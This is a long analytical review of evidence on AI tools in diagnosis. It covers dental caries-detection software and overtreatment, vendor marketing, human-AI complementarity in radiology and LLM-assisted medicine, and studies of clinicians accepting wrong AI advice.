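With AI, the dentist finds 32 more lesions and raises 98 more false alarms, or about four extra findings for each extra lesion. A dentist who drills 2% of findings, the panel's rate for enamel lesions, will place about eight extra fillings for every 100 extra lesions found. The AI will then reduce total fillings in the long run if more than 8% of those lesions would otherwise have needed a filling later, and if preventive care halts all the lesions that the dentist doesn't drill. For a dentist who drills 20% of findings, that share would have to exceed about 80%, so the same software could reduce fillings in one practice and increase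 them in another.

This crude calculation assumes that dentists drill false alarms as often as real lesions, but false alarms may look fainter, which would make dentists less likely to drill them. It also leaves out the chance that a dentist will find a missed lesion at the next visit, while it is still in the enamel, which would make finding it today less valuable.

Schwendicke and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation for the Berlin trial. They fed the dentists' accuracy and treatment choices into a Markov model, a simulation in which a tooth moves between conditions, such as filled or lost, with set probabilities. The model followed simulated patients' back teeth from age 31 for the rest of their lives, counting repeat treatments and replacements at German prices. A tooth lasted an average of 49 years and cost about €330, with or without AI. AI was the more cost-effective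 choice in 41% of simulations, compared with 43% for working without it.

Schwendicke and colleagues conclude that the extra invasive treatment added costs and cancelled out the possible gains from better detection, which should have saved some teeth. They suggest that software should help dentists manage decay as well as find it. Schwendicke co-founded the company that sells the software, and so had no commercial reason to want this result. But the model relies on what dentists said they would do about stored X-rays. With a patient in the chair, they could examine the tooth and might drill less.

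*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Dentists' Decision-Making Process During Caries Detection*, a trial registered by Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands (NCT07027189), would test treatment decisions more directly. In this crossover trial, 25 dentists with at least three years' experience will read the same bitewings with and without AI, a month apart, and choose no treatment, non-invasive treatment or a filling for each lesion. The software marks decay but doesn't suggest a treatment. One group will start with the AI and the other without it, so the effect of practice shouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the software, as it could have been in Amsterdam.

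No results from the trial had appeared by early October 2026, and the available registry copies still list it as not yet recruiting. The trial may show whether AI leads dentists to treat more, but it would be harder to show that they treat better, because the registry entry describes a reference standard for the diagnosis but none for the right treatment.

### Diagnostic inflation

Moezzi and Hofmann (2026), in *Selling Sickness or Helping Patients in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, warn of "diagnostic inflation", a widening of diagnostic thresholds or categories that makes treatment more likely without a clear clinical need. They argue that software flags faint changes that a busy dentist would pass over, and that some of these are too mild or uncertain to need treatment. People tend to assume that anything detectable should be treated. A computer's mark also looks more objective than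 it is, so dentists and patients are less likely to question it. Where dentists earn more by drilling, they also have a financial incentive to treat.

The Berlin results fit this argument, but Moezzi and Hofmann did not measure treatment themselves, and there are good counterarguments. One is that dentists miss so much decay that most of the extra findings may be decay they should have caught earlier. According to *Performance evaluation of AI-based caries detection technology and its educational training module*, a systematic review of 117 studies found that practitioners' average sensitivity for decay between the teeth was only 24%.

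AI can also reduce false alarms, as it did in Pul and colleagues' trial and in Amsterdam. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues infer that patients would get fewer unnecessary fillings, although the general dentists and radiologists in their study also found fewer real lesions with AI.

This second reply only addresses AI marks on sound teeth. A real lesion may never grow enough to need a filling, and a dentist who drills it overtreats the patient even though the finding was correct. Reader studies can't show how often this happens because they use X-rays from a single point in time. Researchers would have to leave some AI-detected lesions undrilled and monitor them for years.

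A third defence is that AI makes dentists more consistent. Tanz (2026), chief executive of Pearl, a Los Angeles company that sells software for marking dental X-rays, makes this case in *AI in Dentistry*. Tanz says that when Pearl asked 136 dentists to review 11 X-rays, they never agreed unanimously and agreed on any given problem less than half the time. Unanimity is hard to reach among 136 people. Even if each had a 99% chance of giving the standard answer, all of them would give it only about a quarter of the time. The low agreement on individual problems is more worrying, and Wu and colleagues did find that pairs of dentists agreed with each other more often when they used AI. But if dentists all follow software with a low threshold for marking problems, they will agree and overtreat.

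Pearl's own count of tooth decay in the US shows how much such counts depend on the threshold for decay. DrBicuspid's *Pearl AI index finds dental decay underestimated by CDC* reports that the company analyzed more than 26 million X-rays from 15 million patients and found an average of 6.07 decayed teeth per US adult. The figure from NHANES, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's national health survey, is 0.7.

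The two counts differ in method and population. NHANES examiners look at and feel the teeth, so they miss much of the early decay between teeth. Pearl's figures come from dental patients who had X-rays, while NHANES also includes people who rarely see a dentist. Population probably explains less of the gap than method, since the two sources nearly agree on missing teeth (2.16 against 2) and restored teeth (7.01 against 6), which are easy to count by either method.

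The number of teeth marked as decayed also depends on the threshold at which the software counts a shadow as decay. Suppose an adult has 28 teeth, one of them decayed. Software with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity would mark an average of 3.5 teeth in that mouth. If the manufacturer lowered the threshold so that sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity fell to 80%, it would mark 6.3. NHANES may well miss a lot of decay, but Pearl would have to check a sample of its marks against a reference standard to show how much. The index also covers 737 million teeth, or 49 per patient, so it must have counted some teeth more than once. Even if all six teeth were decayed, they would not necessarily all need fillings, since the Amsterdam panel would have filled about a quarter of the lesions it found.

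### How dentists use the software

The American Dental Association Health Policy Institute's *Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient* (2026) reports the results of a US survey of dentists. Of the respondents, 43.3% used AI for at least one task and 22.8% used it for imaging and diagnostics. Another 25.4% planned to use it for imaging. Fewer than 5% used it to recommend treatments, and 82.6% had no plans to. The institute attributes this caution partly to fears that AI will replace human judgment and that its errors will lead to overtreatment and misdiagnosis. One dentist who had tried it on X-rays estimated that it was about 30% accurate.

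The institute concludes that dentists don't want to use AI for clinical decision-making. In practice, it is hard to separate imaging from those decisions, because AI marks on an X-ray can change treatment decisions, as in the Berlin trial. So the 22.8% who use AI for imaging are a better guide than the 5% to how many dentists' treatment decisions AI might affect.

The American Dental Association has invested money from its reserves in Pearl and, earlier, in its competitor Overjet, according to ADA News' *ADA invests in Pearl*. The article describes the investments as strictly financial and not an endorsement of any product, but it also quotes Tanz as saying that the money "validates AI as a pivotal technology in modern dentistry". The association is now developing a standard for labels that would state what a dental AI tool is for, how well it performs and where it falls short. Dentists could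 use such a label to learn a product's operating point before buying it, but the labels would describe products from both companies in which the association has invested.

### Showing the marks to patients

Dentists can also use the AI's colored marks to persuade patients, and 13.2% of dentists in the association's survey used AI to explain their findings. Moezzi and Hofmann studied how four companies advertised their software in autumn 2025. Pearl claimed that AI increased patients' acceptance of crowns by 34%, fillings by 19%, and scaling and root planing (a deep cleaning below the gum line) by 37%. It also told dentists that the images make a treatment plan "harder for patients to question". Overjet advertised 25% higher acceptance and an 18-fold return on investment, and VideaHealth promised to find hidden revenue in a practice's existing X-rays.

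Moezzi and Hofmann chose material for its relevance to themes such as revenue and patient communication, so their sample can't show how much of the companies' marketing is like this. The companies reported the percentages themselves. Even if the percentages are accurate, acceptance is a poor measure of good care, because it rises whether patients agree to fillings they need or fillings they don't. In the example above, the dentist who uses AI and drills readily would propose 41 fillings, 26 of them in sound surfaces. A skeptical patient might refuse some of those 26, and an image designed to overcome that skepticism would remove one of the few remaining checks on unnecessary treatment.

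Moezzi and Hofmann accept that the same image might equally persuade a reluctant patient to have a serious cavity treated. Tanz argues that overlays let patients see what the dentist sees and take part in the discussion. To do that, patients also need to know the software's confidence in each finding, which a plain patch of color doesn't show. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend software that displays the stage of each lesion and its confidence across the image. A patient who could see "enamel only, low confidence" would have a reason to ask whether treatment could wait.

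### Pressure from employers and insurers

In 2026 Joanna Stern, a former *Wall Street Journal* columnist, accused dental practices of using AI to sell unnecessary work. She made the claim in her book *I Am Not a Robot* and in a May interview with *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* podcast, and Landymore repeated it in *Dentists Are Using AI to Scare Patients Into Unnecessary Dental Work*. A dentist who used Pearl's software had told Stern that she had a lot of plaque and needed gum treatment, which would take four visits and cost thousands of dollars. Several other dentists thought better cleaning at home would be enough, and she never had the treatment. Dental office employees then told her that their bosses could see the AI's readings and asked them why they had not drilled a tooth or sold a gum treatment.

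Landymore's article makes the problem sound more widespread than Stern's words do. Under the headline about unnecessary work, it quotes her as saying "It's happening almost everywhere", but in the longer passage it quotes, she is describing the use of AI in dentistry. Even that claim is hard to reconcile with the association's figure of 22.8%, although the institute notes that other research has found higher use. The employees' anonymous accounts are evidence that some practices apply this pressure, but they don't show how common it is, because people with a complaint are more likely to talk to a reporter.

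Tanz replied that the plaque was there and that the other dentists had disagreed with the treatment, not with Pearl's finding. By Stern's account, they thought the AI made the plaque look worse than it was. But even if Tanz is right, his reply does little to answer her complaint, because a correct finding still led to an expensive proposal that several dentists thought unnecessary.

Schuhmacher (2026), Pearl's director of clinical AI, concedes in *Dentistry's Trust Problem* that the upselling charge "may sometimes be true", but says that good practice is the dentist's responsibility. She adds that two dentists can reasonably differ over the same X-ray. A dentist might monitor a small lesion in a patient who comes every six months, while a patient who has extensive decay and has stayed away for years may need treatment at once.

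That account of dentistry is sensible, but it doesn't fit well with what Pearl sells to dental chains. In a press release about Coast Dental, a chain of 88 practices, Pearl says its software shows trends in diagnosis, case acceptance and production (the value of treatment delivered) across locations. It also flags patients with untreated conditions before they arrive, so staff can prepare for "same-day dentistry opportunities". Another chain, DECA Dental Group, adopted the software after a pilot study in which, according to Pearl, case acceptance improved and the early return on investment was significant. PDS Health (2026), which supports more than 1,100 practices, announced that it would use Pearl for practice-level reporting, citing more consistent diagnosis as one reason.

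These announcements show that managers can compare findings with treatment sold, which makes the employees' story plausible. They don't show that managers use the figures to press dentists, and Pearl promises in both releases to preserve clinicians' autonomy. Much depends on how a chain interprets findings that its dentists choose not to drill. A careful dentist who made the same decisions as the Amsterdam panel would leave 111 of 152 lesions unfilled, and would look like a poor performer on a report that counts untreated findings as missed opportunities.

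The same records could expose overtreatment. This was a problem in dentistry long before AI, and Davis, in *I, Dentist*, attributes it partly to economic pressure and partly to real uncertainty about what a tooth needs. In The New Republic's *More Reasons to Hate the Dentist*, the journalist Ferris Jabr describes a California dentist who performed 18 root canals on one patient within five years. The dentist who took over the practice discovered the pattern by going through years of patient files. A chain with AI findings for every X-ray could search much faster for dentists who fill far more teeth than the images seem to justify. However, the chain may have little incentive to search, since overtreatment brings in money.

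Insurers have the opposite incentive because they pay for the fillings. Moezzi and Hofmann report that Overjet's marketing promises to align dentists and payers for the benefit of patients, but there is little public evidence on how insurers use such tools or how often they refuse claims because of them. An insurer that checked claims with the software tested in Amsterdam might catch some fillings in sound teeth. But in that test, the software did not mark 45% of the surfaces where the expert panel saw decay, although many of those lesions would not have needed a filling anyway.

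## Do clinicians with AI outperform clinicians or AI alone?

Most of the dental studies compared dentists who had the software with dentists who didn't. That comparison can show that AI helps the dentist, which researchers call augmentation. Complementarity also requires the dentist and the software together to do better than the software alone. The study of early-career dentists in China tested dentists alone, the software alone, and the two together. Whether it showed complementarity depends on the measure, because dentists using the software found more decay than the software did alone but also raised more false alarms.

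*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* cites a growing body of evidence that clinicians and AI together can outperform either alone. In one of the studies it lists, AI drafts made chest X-ray reporting faster and more sensitive. Unless that study also scored the AI by itself, it shows only that the drafts helped the readers, not that readers with AI outperform AI alone.

Which comparison matters depends on how the AI will be used. If a clinician must approve every diagnosis, the hospital needs to know whether its clinicians do better with the tool than without it. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the relevant question for clinical practice. A health service considering letting software decide some cases also needs to know how well the AI performs alone.

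### The arithmetic of complementarity

Suppose a clinician and an AI tool each judge the same 100 cases alone. Both are right in 70, only the AI is right in 15, only the clinician is right in 10, and neither is right in 5. The clinician's accuracy is 80% and the AI's is 85%.

Now the clinician sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. If the 70 cases that both got right stay right and the 5 that both got wrong stay wrong, the result depends on how many of the AI's 15 corrections the clinician accepts (relative AI reliance) and how many of his or her own 10 right answers the clinician keeps (relative self-reliance):

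Joint accuracy = 0.70 + 0.15 × relative AI reliance + 0.10 × relative self-reliance

With values of 0.5 and 0.6, joint accuracy is 83.5%, which is higher than the clinician's accuracy alone but lower than the AI's alone. With values of 0.6 and 0.7, joint accuracy is 86%, which is higher than either achieves alone.

The pair beats the clinician if the clinician accepts more corrections than new errors. To beat the AI, the clinician must catch more of its errors than the number of its right answers he or she rejects:

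0.10 × relative self-reliance > 0.15 × (1 − relative AI reliance)

A clinician who accepts half of the AI's corrections must keep more than 75% of their own right answers, while one who accepts 60% of the corrections must keep more than 60% of those answers.

A clinician who switched at random would end up between 80% and 85%, however often they switched. Beating the AI requires more than a slight ability to tell right advice from wrong. The clinician who reached 83.5% accepted right advice 50% of the time and wrong advice 40%.

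The assumption about the 5 shared errors is reasonable for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers must be the same, but weaker for open-ended diagnosis. An LLM might suggest the wrong disease but mention a test result that leads the physician to the right one, which would make joint accuracy higher than the formula predicts.

### Results across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some participants were doctors, but many were students or online workers. They combined different kinds of scores using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

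On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, with a margin of error from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One study in the review shows both patterns with the same screen layout and pool of participants, and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which is below the AI's own score. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer.

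That may be true, but the split could also arise without it. Suppose a clinician accepts 40% of the AI's corrections and keeps 80% of their own right answers. In the example above, joint accuracy would be 84%, one point below the AI. If the clinician were instead right in 85% of cases and the AI in 80%, the same reliance would give 86%, one point above the clinician. The clinician is no better at judging advice in the second case, but people who mostly stick to their own answers lose less when those answers are more often right than the AI's.

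*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzed all 74 papers in the review and attributed the negative average to experiments that paid too little attention to human learning. This is a fair criticism of the experiments, since people who never find out whether the advice was right have little chance to learn when to follow it. But many clinicians are in a similar position. A radiologist, for example, may never hear what happened to the patient.

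Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update limited to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. For *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. The results hardly changed. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's own score, so the rest could not test whether people with AI outperform both. The update covers all fields, not just medicine, and errors by the agents could have affected the figures.

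*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in clinical settings, concludes that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that clinicians with AI rarely outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a broader survey of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits for clinicians working with AI. The studies usually measured short-term performance on tasks and seldom measured patient outcomes.

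Pairing a person with AI can also be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a randomized study of staff checking whether cancer patients were eligible for trials. Staff who used AI were as accurate as those who read the charts by hand, and substantially faster.

### Radiologists with an AI that beats most of them

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that best explains why clinicians paired with AI fall short. In it, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI's predictions, or with both. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The reference standard was the average judgement of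 five experienced chest radiologists who had the X-ray and the history.

The AI, an academic model from 2019, used only the X-ray. Its AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. AUC is the chance that a reader gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the AUC for the best weighted combination of the radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction. It was 0.88, so the radiologists' judgements did contain information missing from the AI's predictions, and the two together could have beaten the AI alone by a small margin.

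The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though the radiologists moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability and fell when the AI's prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

An ideal reasoner, in the sense of Bayes' rule, would never do worse on average for having more information. To see where the radiologists departed from this ideal, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a simple model to cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI:

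Log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × radiologist's own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. For the ideal reasoner, b and d are both 1, and the evidence from the AI includes only what it adds to the radiologist's own knowledge. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. That mistake alone would have made the AI less helpful but never harmful. Radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, and the researchers needed this second mistake to explain the harm.

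This second mistake can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 20%, and the AI then gives 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights the radiologist would raise the estimate to about 30%. But suppose the AI usually gives 40% when radiologists see a shadow like this one. Its 30% is then weak evidence against disease, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist in the opposite direction to the one that independence would suggest.

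Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the gap between the radiologists' stated probability and the panel's answer. This gap averaged 0.22, and their estimates imply that ideal use of the AI would have reduced it by about 0.08, or roughly a third, across all cases. That figure depends on how well the stated probabilities captured what the radiologists knew, and the researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. The finding that AI assistance had no average benefit is more secure, because it comes directly from the randomized comparison and held up under several other versions of the reference standard. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

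An average effect of zero could mean that the AI made no difference to anyone, or that it helped some radiologists and harmed others. In this experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI. That figure alone can't show which explanation is right, because about half would have improved by chance if the AI had made no difference. Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 140 radiologists to see who did better with AI and who did worse. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of the results, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, warned that giving AI to everyone could harm some physicians while helping others, according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*.

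This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that juniors benefit more, but a tendency across 52 studies of different tools can be weak or absent among radiologists using a single tool. A hospital could not safely rely on either result to give the AI only to its juniors. How well radiologists know their own accuracy is a more promising predictor of who benefits. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their accuracy gained more from the AI.

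### Physicians with a language model

In the best-known trial of an LLM in diagnosis, Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap with a different kind of AI. According to Sánchez, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4 is now an old model, and physicians have had more practice with LLMs since. In 2026, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues updated their 2025 paper, *First, do NOHARM*, with a randomized crossover study of a much newer model, GPT-5.4. They took 100 real cases in which a primary-care physician had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists rated the benefit and harm of each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Then 101 generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases: two with no AI, two with GPT-5.4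 to chat with and two with any resource they liked.

This time, plans scored higher when physicians could use GPT-5.4 or any resource than when they had no AI. The gap was even wider between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomized, so keener or more careful physicians may have chosen to use AI. Physicians with AI still scored below leading LLMs alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues read the chats to find out why. GPT-5.4 often recommended something valuable that the physician then left out of the plan. Physicians also had good ideas that GPT-5.4 had missed. If the physicians had included its valuable recommendations, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians' plans and GPT-5.4's answers. This is a best case, because it assumes that physicians would recognize every valuable recommendation. Physicians who used the AI averaged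 only 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and longer chats were not associated with better scores.

The scoring may exaggerate how far behind the physicians were. Most of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, so a complete list of actions scores well. An LLM can easily write a long list, while a physician typing a plan for a study may leave out steps they would take in practice. Even so, the physicians had presumably seen some of the omitted recommendations and rejected or overlooked them.

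*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of different ways for clinicians to work with AI on diagnoses, suggests that poor collaboration may be a key obstacle to adoption now that LLMs alone perform so well. Clinicians with AI do sometimes outperform both clinicians alone and AI alone. At one hospital, physicians revised AI-drafted explanations for the families of fictional patients dying in intensive care. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* estimates that health professionals would score 85% of the revised drafts at 4 or higher for medical validity, compared with 65% of the physicians' own texts and 53% of the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues also found more promising results for creating content than for choosing between fixed options. A physician editing a draft can keep the good sentences and replace the bad ones, which a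 radiologist can't do when accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

### What happens as AI gets better?

The performance of AI alone changes as new models are released. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, describes a Harvard-led study published earlier that year in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, outperformed doctors in a series of diagnostic tests. It matched or surpassed well-trained physicians in emergency-room triage scenarios, in choosing tests and in managing cases. These results compare doctors with the AI, so they don't show how doctors would perform with its help. They do suggest that physicians have less to add, and newer models are already in use.

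This table shows how a better AI can affect the pair's performance. The first column of numbers repeats the earlier example, and the second is for a hypothetical AI that is right in 95 of the 100 cases. In both columns, the clinician is equally skilled, accepts 60% of the AI's corrections and keeps 70% of his or her own right answers.

| Cases out of 100 | AI right in 85 | AI right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
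| Both right | 70 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 15 | 17 |
| Only the clinician right | 10 | 2 |
| Neither right | 5 | 3 |
| Clinician alone | 80 | 80 |
| Clinician with AI | 86 | 89.6 |
| Highest possible for the pair | 95 | 97 |

The better AI helps the clinician more, but the pair's accuracy goes from one percentage point above that of the AI alone to more than five points below it. Following the better AI every time would give 95% accuracy. To beat that, the clinician would have to find, among the 19 cases in which they disagree, the two in which the AI is wrong and the clinician is right. A clinician who kept 70% of his or her own right answers in those disagreements would have to accept about 92% of the AI's corrections to beat it.

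On these numbers, a clinician who reviews every decision makes the results worse. Epocrates, a company that provides reference tools for clinicians, summarizes an argument to this effect: physicians are sometimes poor judges of when to trust a model, so their supervision may lower accuracy when its purpose is to protect patients. A small comparison in traditional Chinese medicine gives a milder version of the result. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians' plans for five cases scored an average of 29.0 without AI and 33.6 with it, while the AI alone scored 33.8. The physicians added nothing measurable to the AI's score, though five cases are too few to generalize from. (The paper calls their improvement 116%, but it is 16%.)

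A person can be less accurate than an AI overall and still be more accurate on some cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found this in fact-checking. Their AI judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Whether physicians have a similar advantage over current LLMs depends on which cases each gets wrong, which an overall score doesn't show.

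The arithmetic also gives every error equal weight. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues found errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. If the few errors that a clinician catches are mostly of this kind, the review could be worth having even if it lowers average accuracy. But a clinician may also reject advice that would have prevented severe harm.

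### What a written case leaves out

The main reply to the argument for leaving decisions to AI is that the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial and in the NOHARM study only read about patients, whom they had never met. A physician in a clinic can press on a painful abdomen, notice that a patient is confused or ask again about a symptom that doesn't fit. Giving the physician and the AI the same text removes this advantage. Somebody also had to decide which facts to write down, which is part of diagnosis.

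The radiology experiment offers some direct evidence that such information matters. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. This modest advantage may not last, because symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results are text and numbers, which an LLM can read if the hospital gives it access to the record.

Missing data are harder to deal with. The NOHARM cases came from real correspondence and kept some of the missing information and distracting details of ordinary records. Every model performed worse when physicians reworded the cases or changed details that should not have affected the right advice. An AI's score on one tidy description may therefore overstate how well it would do with what a hurried clinician types.

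Patients' wishes can also change which answer is right. Suppose a panel rates surgery as the best option for an 85-year-old with a slow-growing cancer. A physician who knows that the patient would rather avoid the hospital might sensibly recommend monitoring, but this would count as an error against the reference standard. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues acknowledge that medical decisions depend on patients' preferences and tolerance for uncertainty. An expert panel working from the record can consider these only if somebody wrote them down.

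None of this proves that the clinician should make the final decision. A nurse could examine the patient, ask what she wants and record both for the AI. The case for involving the clinician is strongest when important information is hard to put into words or the patient works out what she wants by talking it over with someone. To measure how much the clinician's contact with the patient adds, a trial would have to compare three decisions for the same real patients: one by the clinician who has seen them, one by an AI given everything the clinician recorded, and one by the two together.

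## When do clinicians accept wrong AI advice?

Clinicians with AI often score below the AI alone because they reject good advice. They also lose accuracy by accepting bad advice, though estimates of how much vary widely across experiments. Part of the variation comes from the kind of mistake the AI makes. It can mark a disease that isn't there or leave a real one unmarked. A false mark gives the clinician a specific spot to check and dismiss, but when a mark is missing, the clinician has to search an image that looks clear for the disease.

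### False suggestions and missing marks

The best-known experiment on false suggestions is reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

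Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so these figures compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the 60-point gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice hurting. For example, if inexperienced radiologists working alone would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly, good advice added 20 points and bad advice took away 40. The experiment also can't show whether the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to begin with.

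The error rate also limits how well the figures apply to clinical practice. Three in ten suggestions in the main set were wrong, which Sánchez notes is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced readers would get about 62% of ratings right. If they behaved the same way with a tool that erred on 5% of mammograms, they would get about 77% right. But they might be less watchful with a more reliable tool, so each of its mistakes could mislead more of them.

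The simulation could also bias the result in either direction. Real software fails more on some kinds of image than on others, and invented errors may not follow that pattern, so they may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The readings had no consequences for patients. The experiment shows that radiologists at every level can be misled, but it doesn't give a rate that a screening programme could use.

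Older studies of decision-support software suggest a smaller effect on average. A 2012 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%, for example from 20% to about 25%. There is also some evidence of harm outside simulations. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clotting.

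*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report from AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. The team studied both kinds of mistake with a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service looked at 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

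False marks had the opposite effect. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, readers' specificity rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers flagged something when working alone, but only two did with the AI, which had made three marks with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The readers may have taken the low scores as a reason not to worry about something they would otherwise have flagged.

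Another explanation is that the readers flagged less the second time, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity without any influence from the AI. This can't be ruled out because the sessions ran in a fixed order, as they did in the Amsterdam dental study. A 32-point fall seems large for a change of habit over six weeks, but with ten readers and 14 missed cancers, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

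False suggestions were very harmful in the Cologne-led experiment by Dratsch and colleagues but apparently harmless in Nottingham, perhaps because Dratsch and colleagues gave readers a finished rating, while the Nottingham product gave them a place to look and a score to interpret. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when clinicians can easily check its output, such as a mark on an image, though no study he reviews tested this directly.

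Chen's team concludes that developers should focus on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false marks. That would usually mean lowering the threshold for a mark, and extra marks lengthen reading time. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Wrong diagnoses from a language model

A wrong diagnosis from an LLM may be harder to catch than a false mark, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

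The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional resources and advice from ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A random half got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

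Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. If the planted errors hurt only the three cases they appeared in, the adjusted loss on those cases would average about 28 points.

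The trial had no group that worked without AI. Unaltered advice probably raised the scores of the physicians who received it, and those given altered advice still had good advice on three cases. The physicians given altered advice may therefore have done no worse overall than they would have alone. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, gives an enrolment of 50, but the results cover 44. With only 22 physicians in each group, a few dropouts could affect the results if weaker or busier physicians were more likely to leave.

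Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that the result is the ordinary effect of wrong information on reasoning and so isn't evidence of automation bias. A physician who hears a confident misdiagnosis from a colleague also tends to reason worse about the case. Showing automation bias would require a record of whether physicians checked the advice, but the trial's main outcomes were diagnostic scores.

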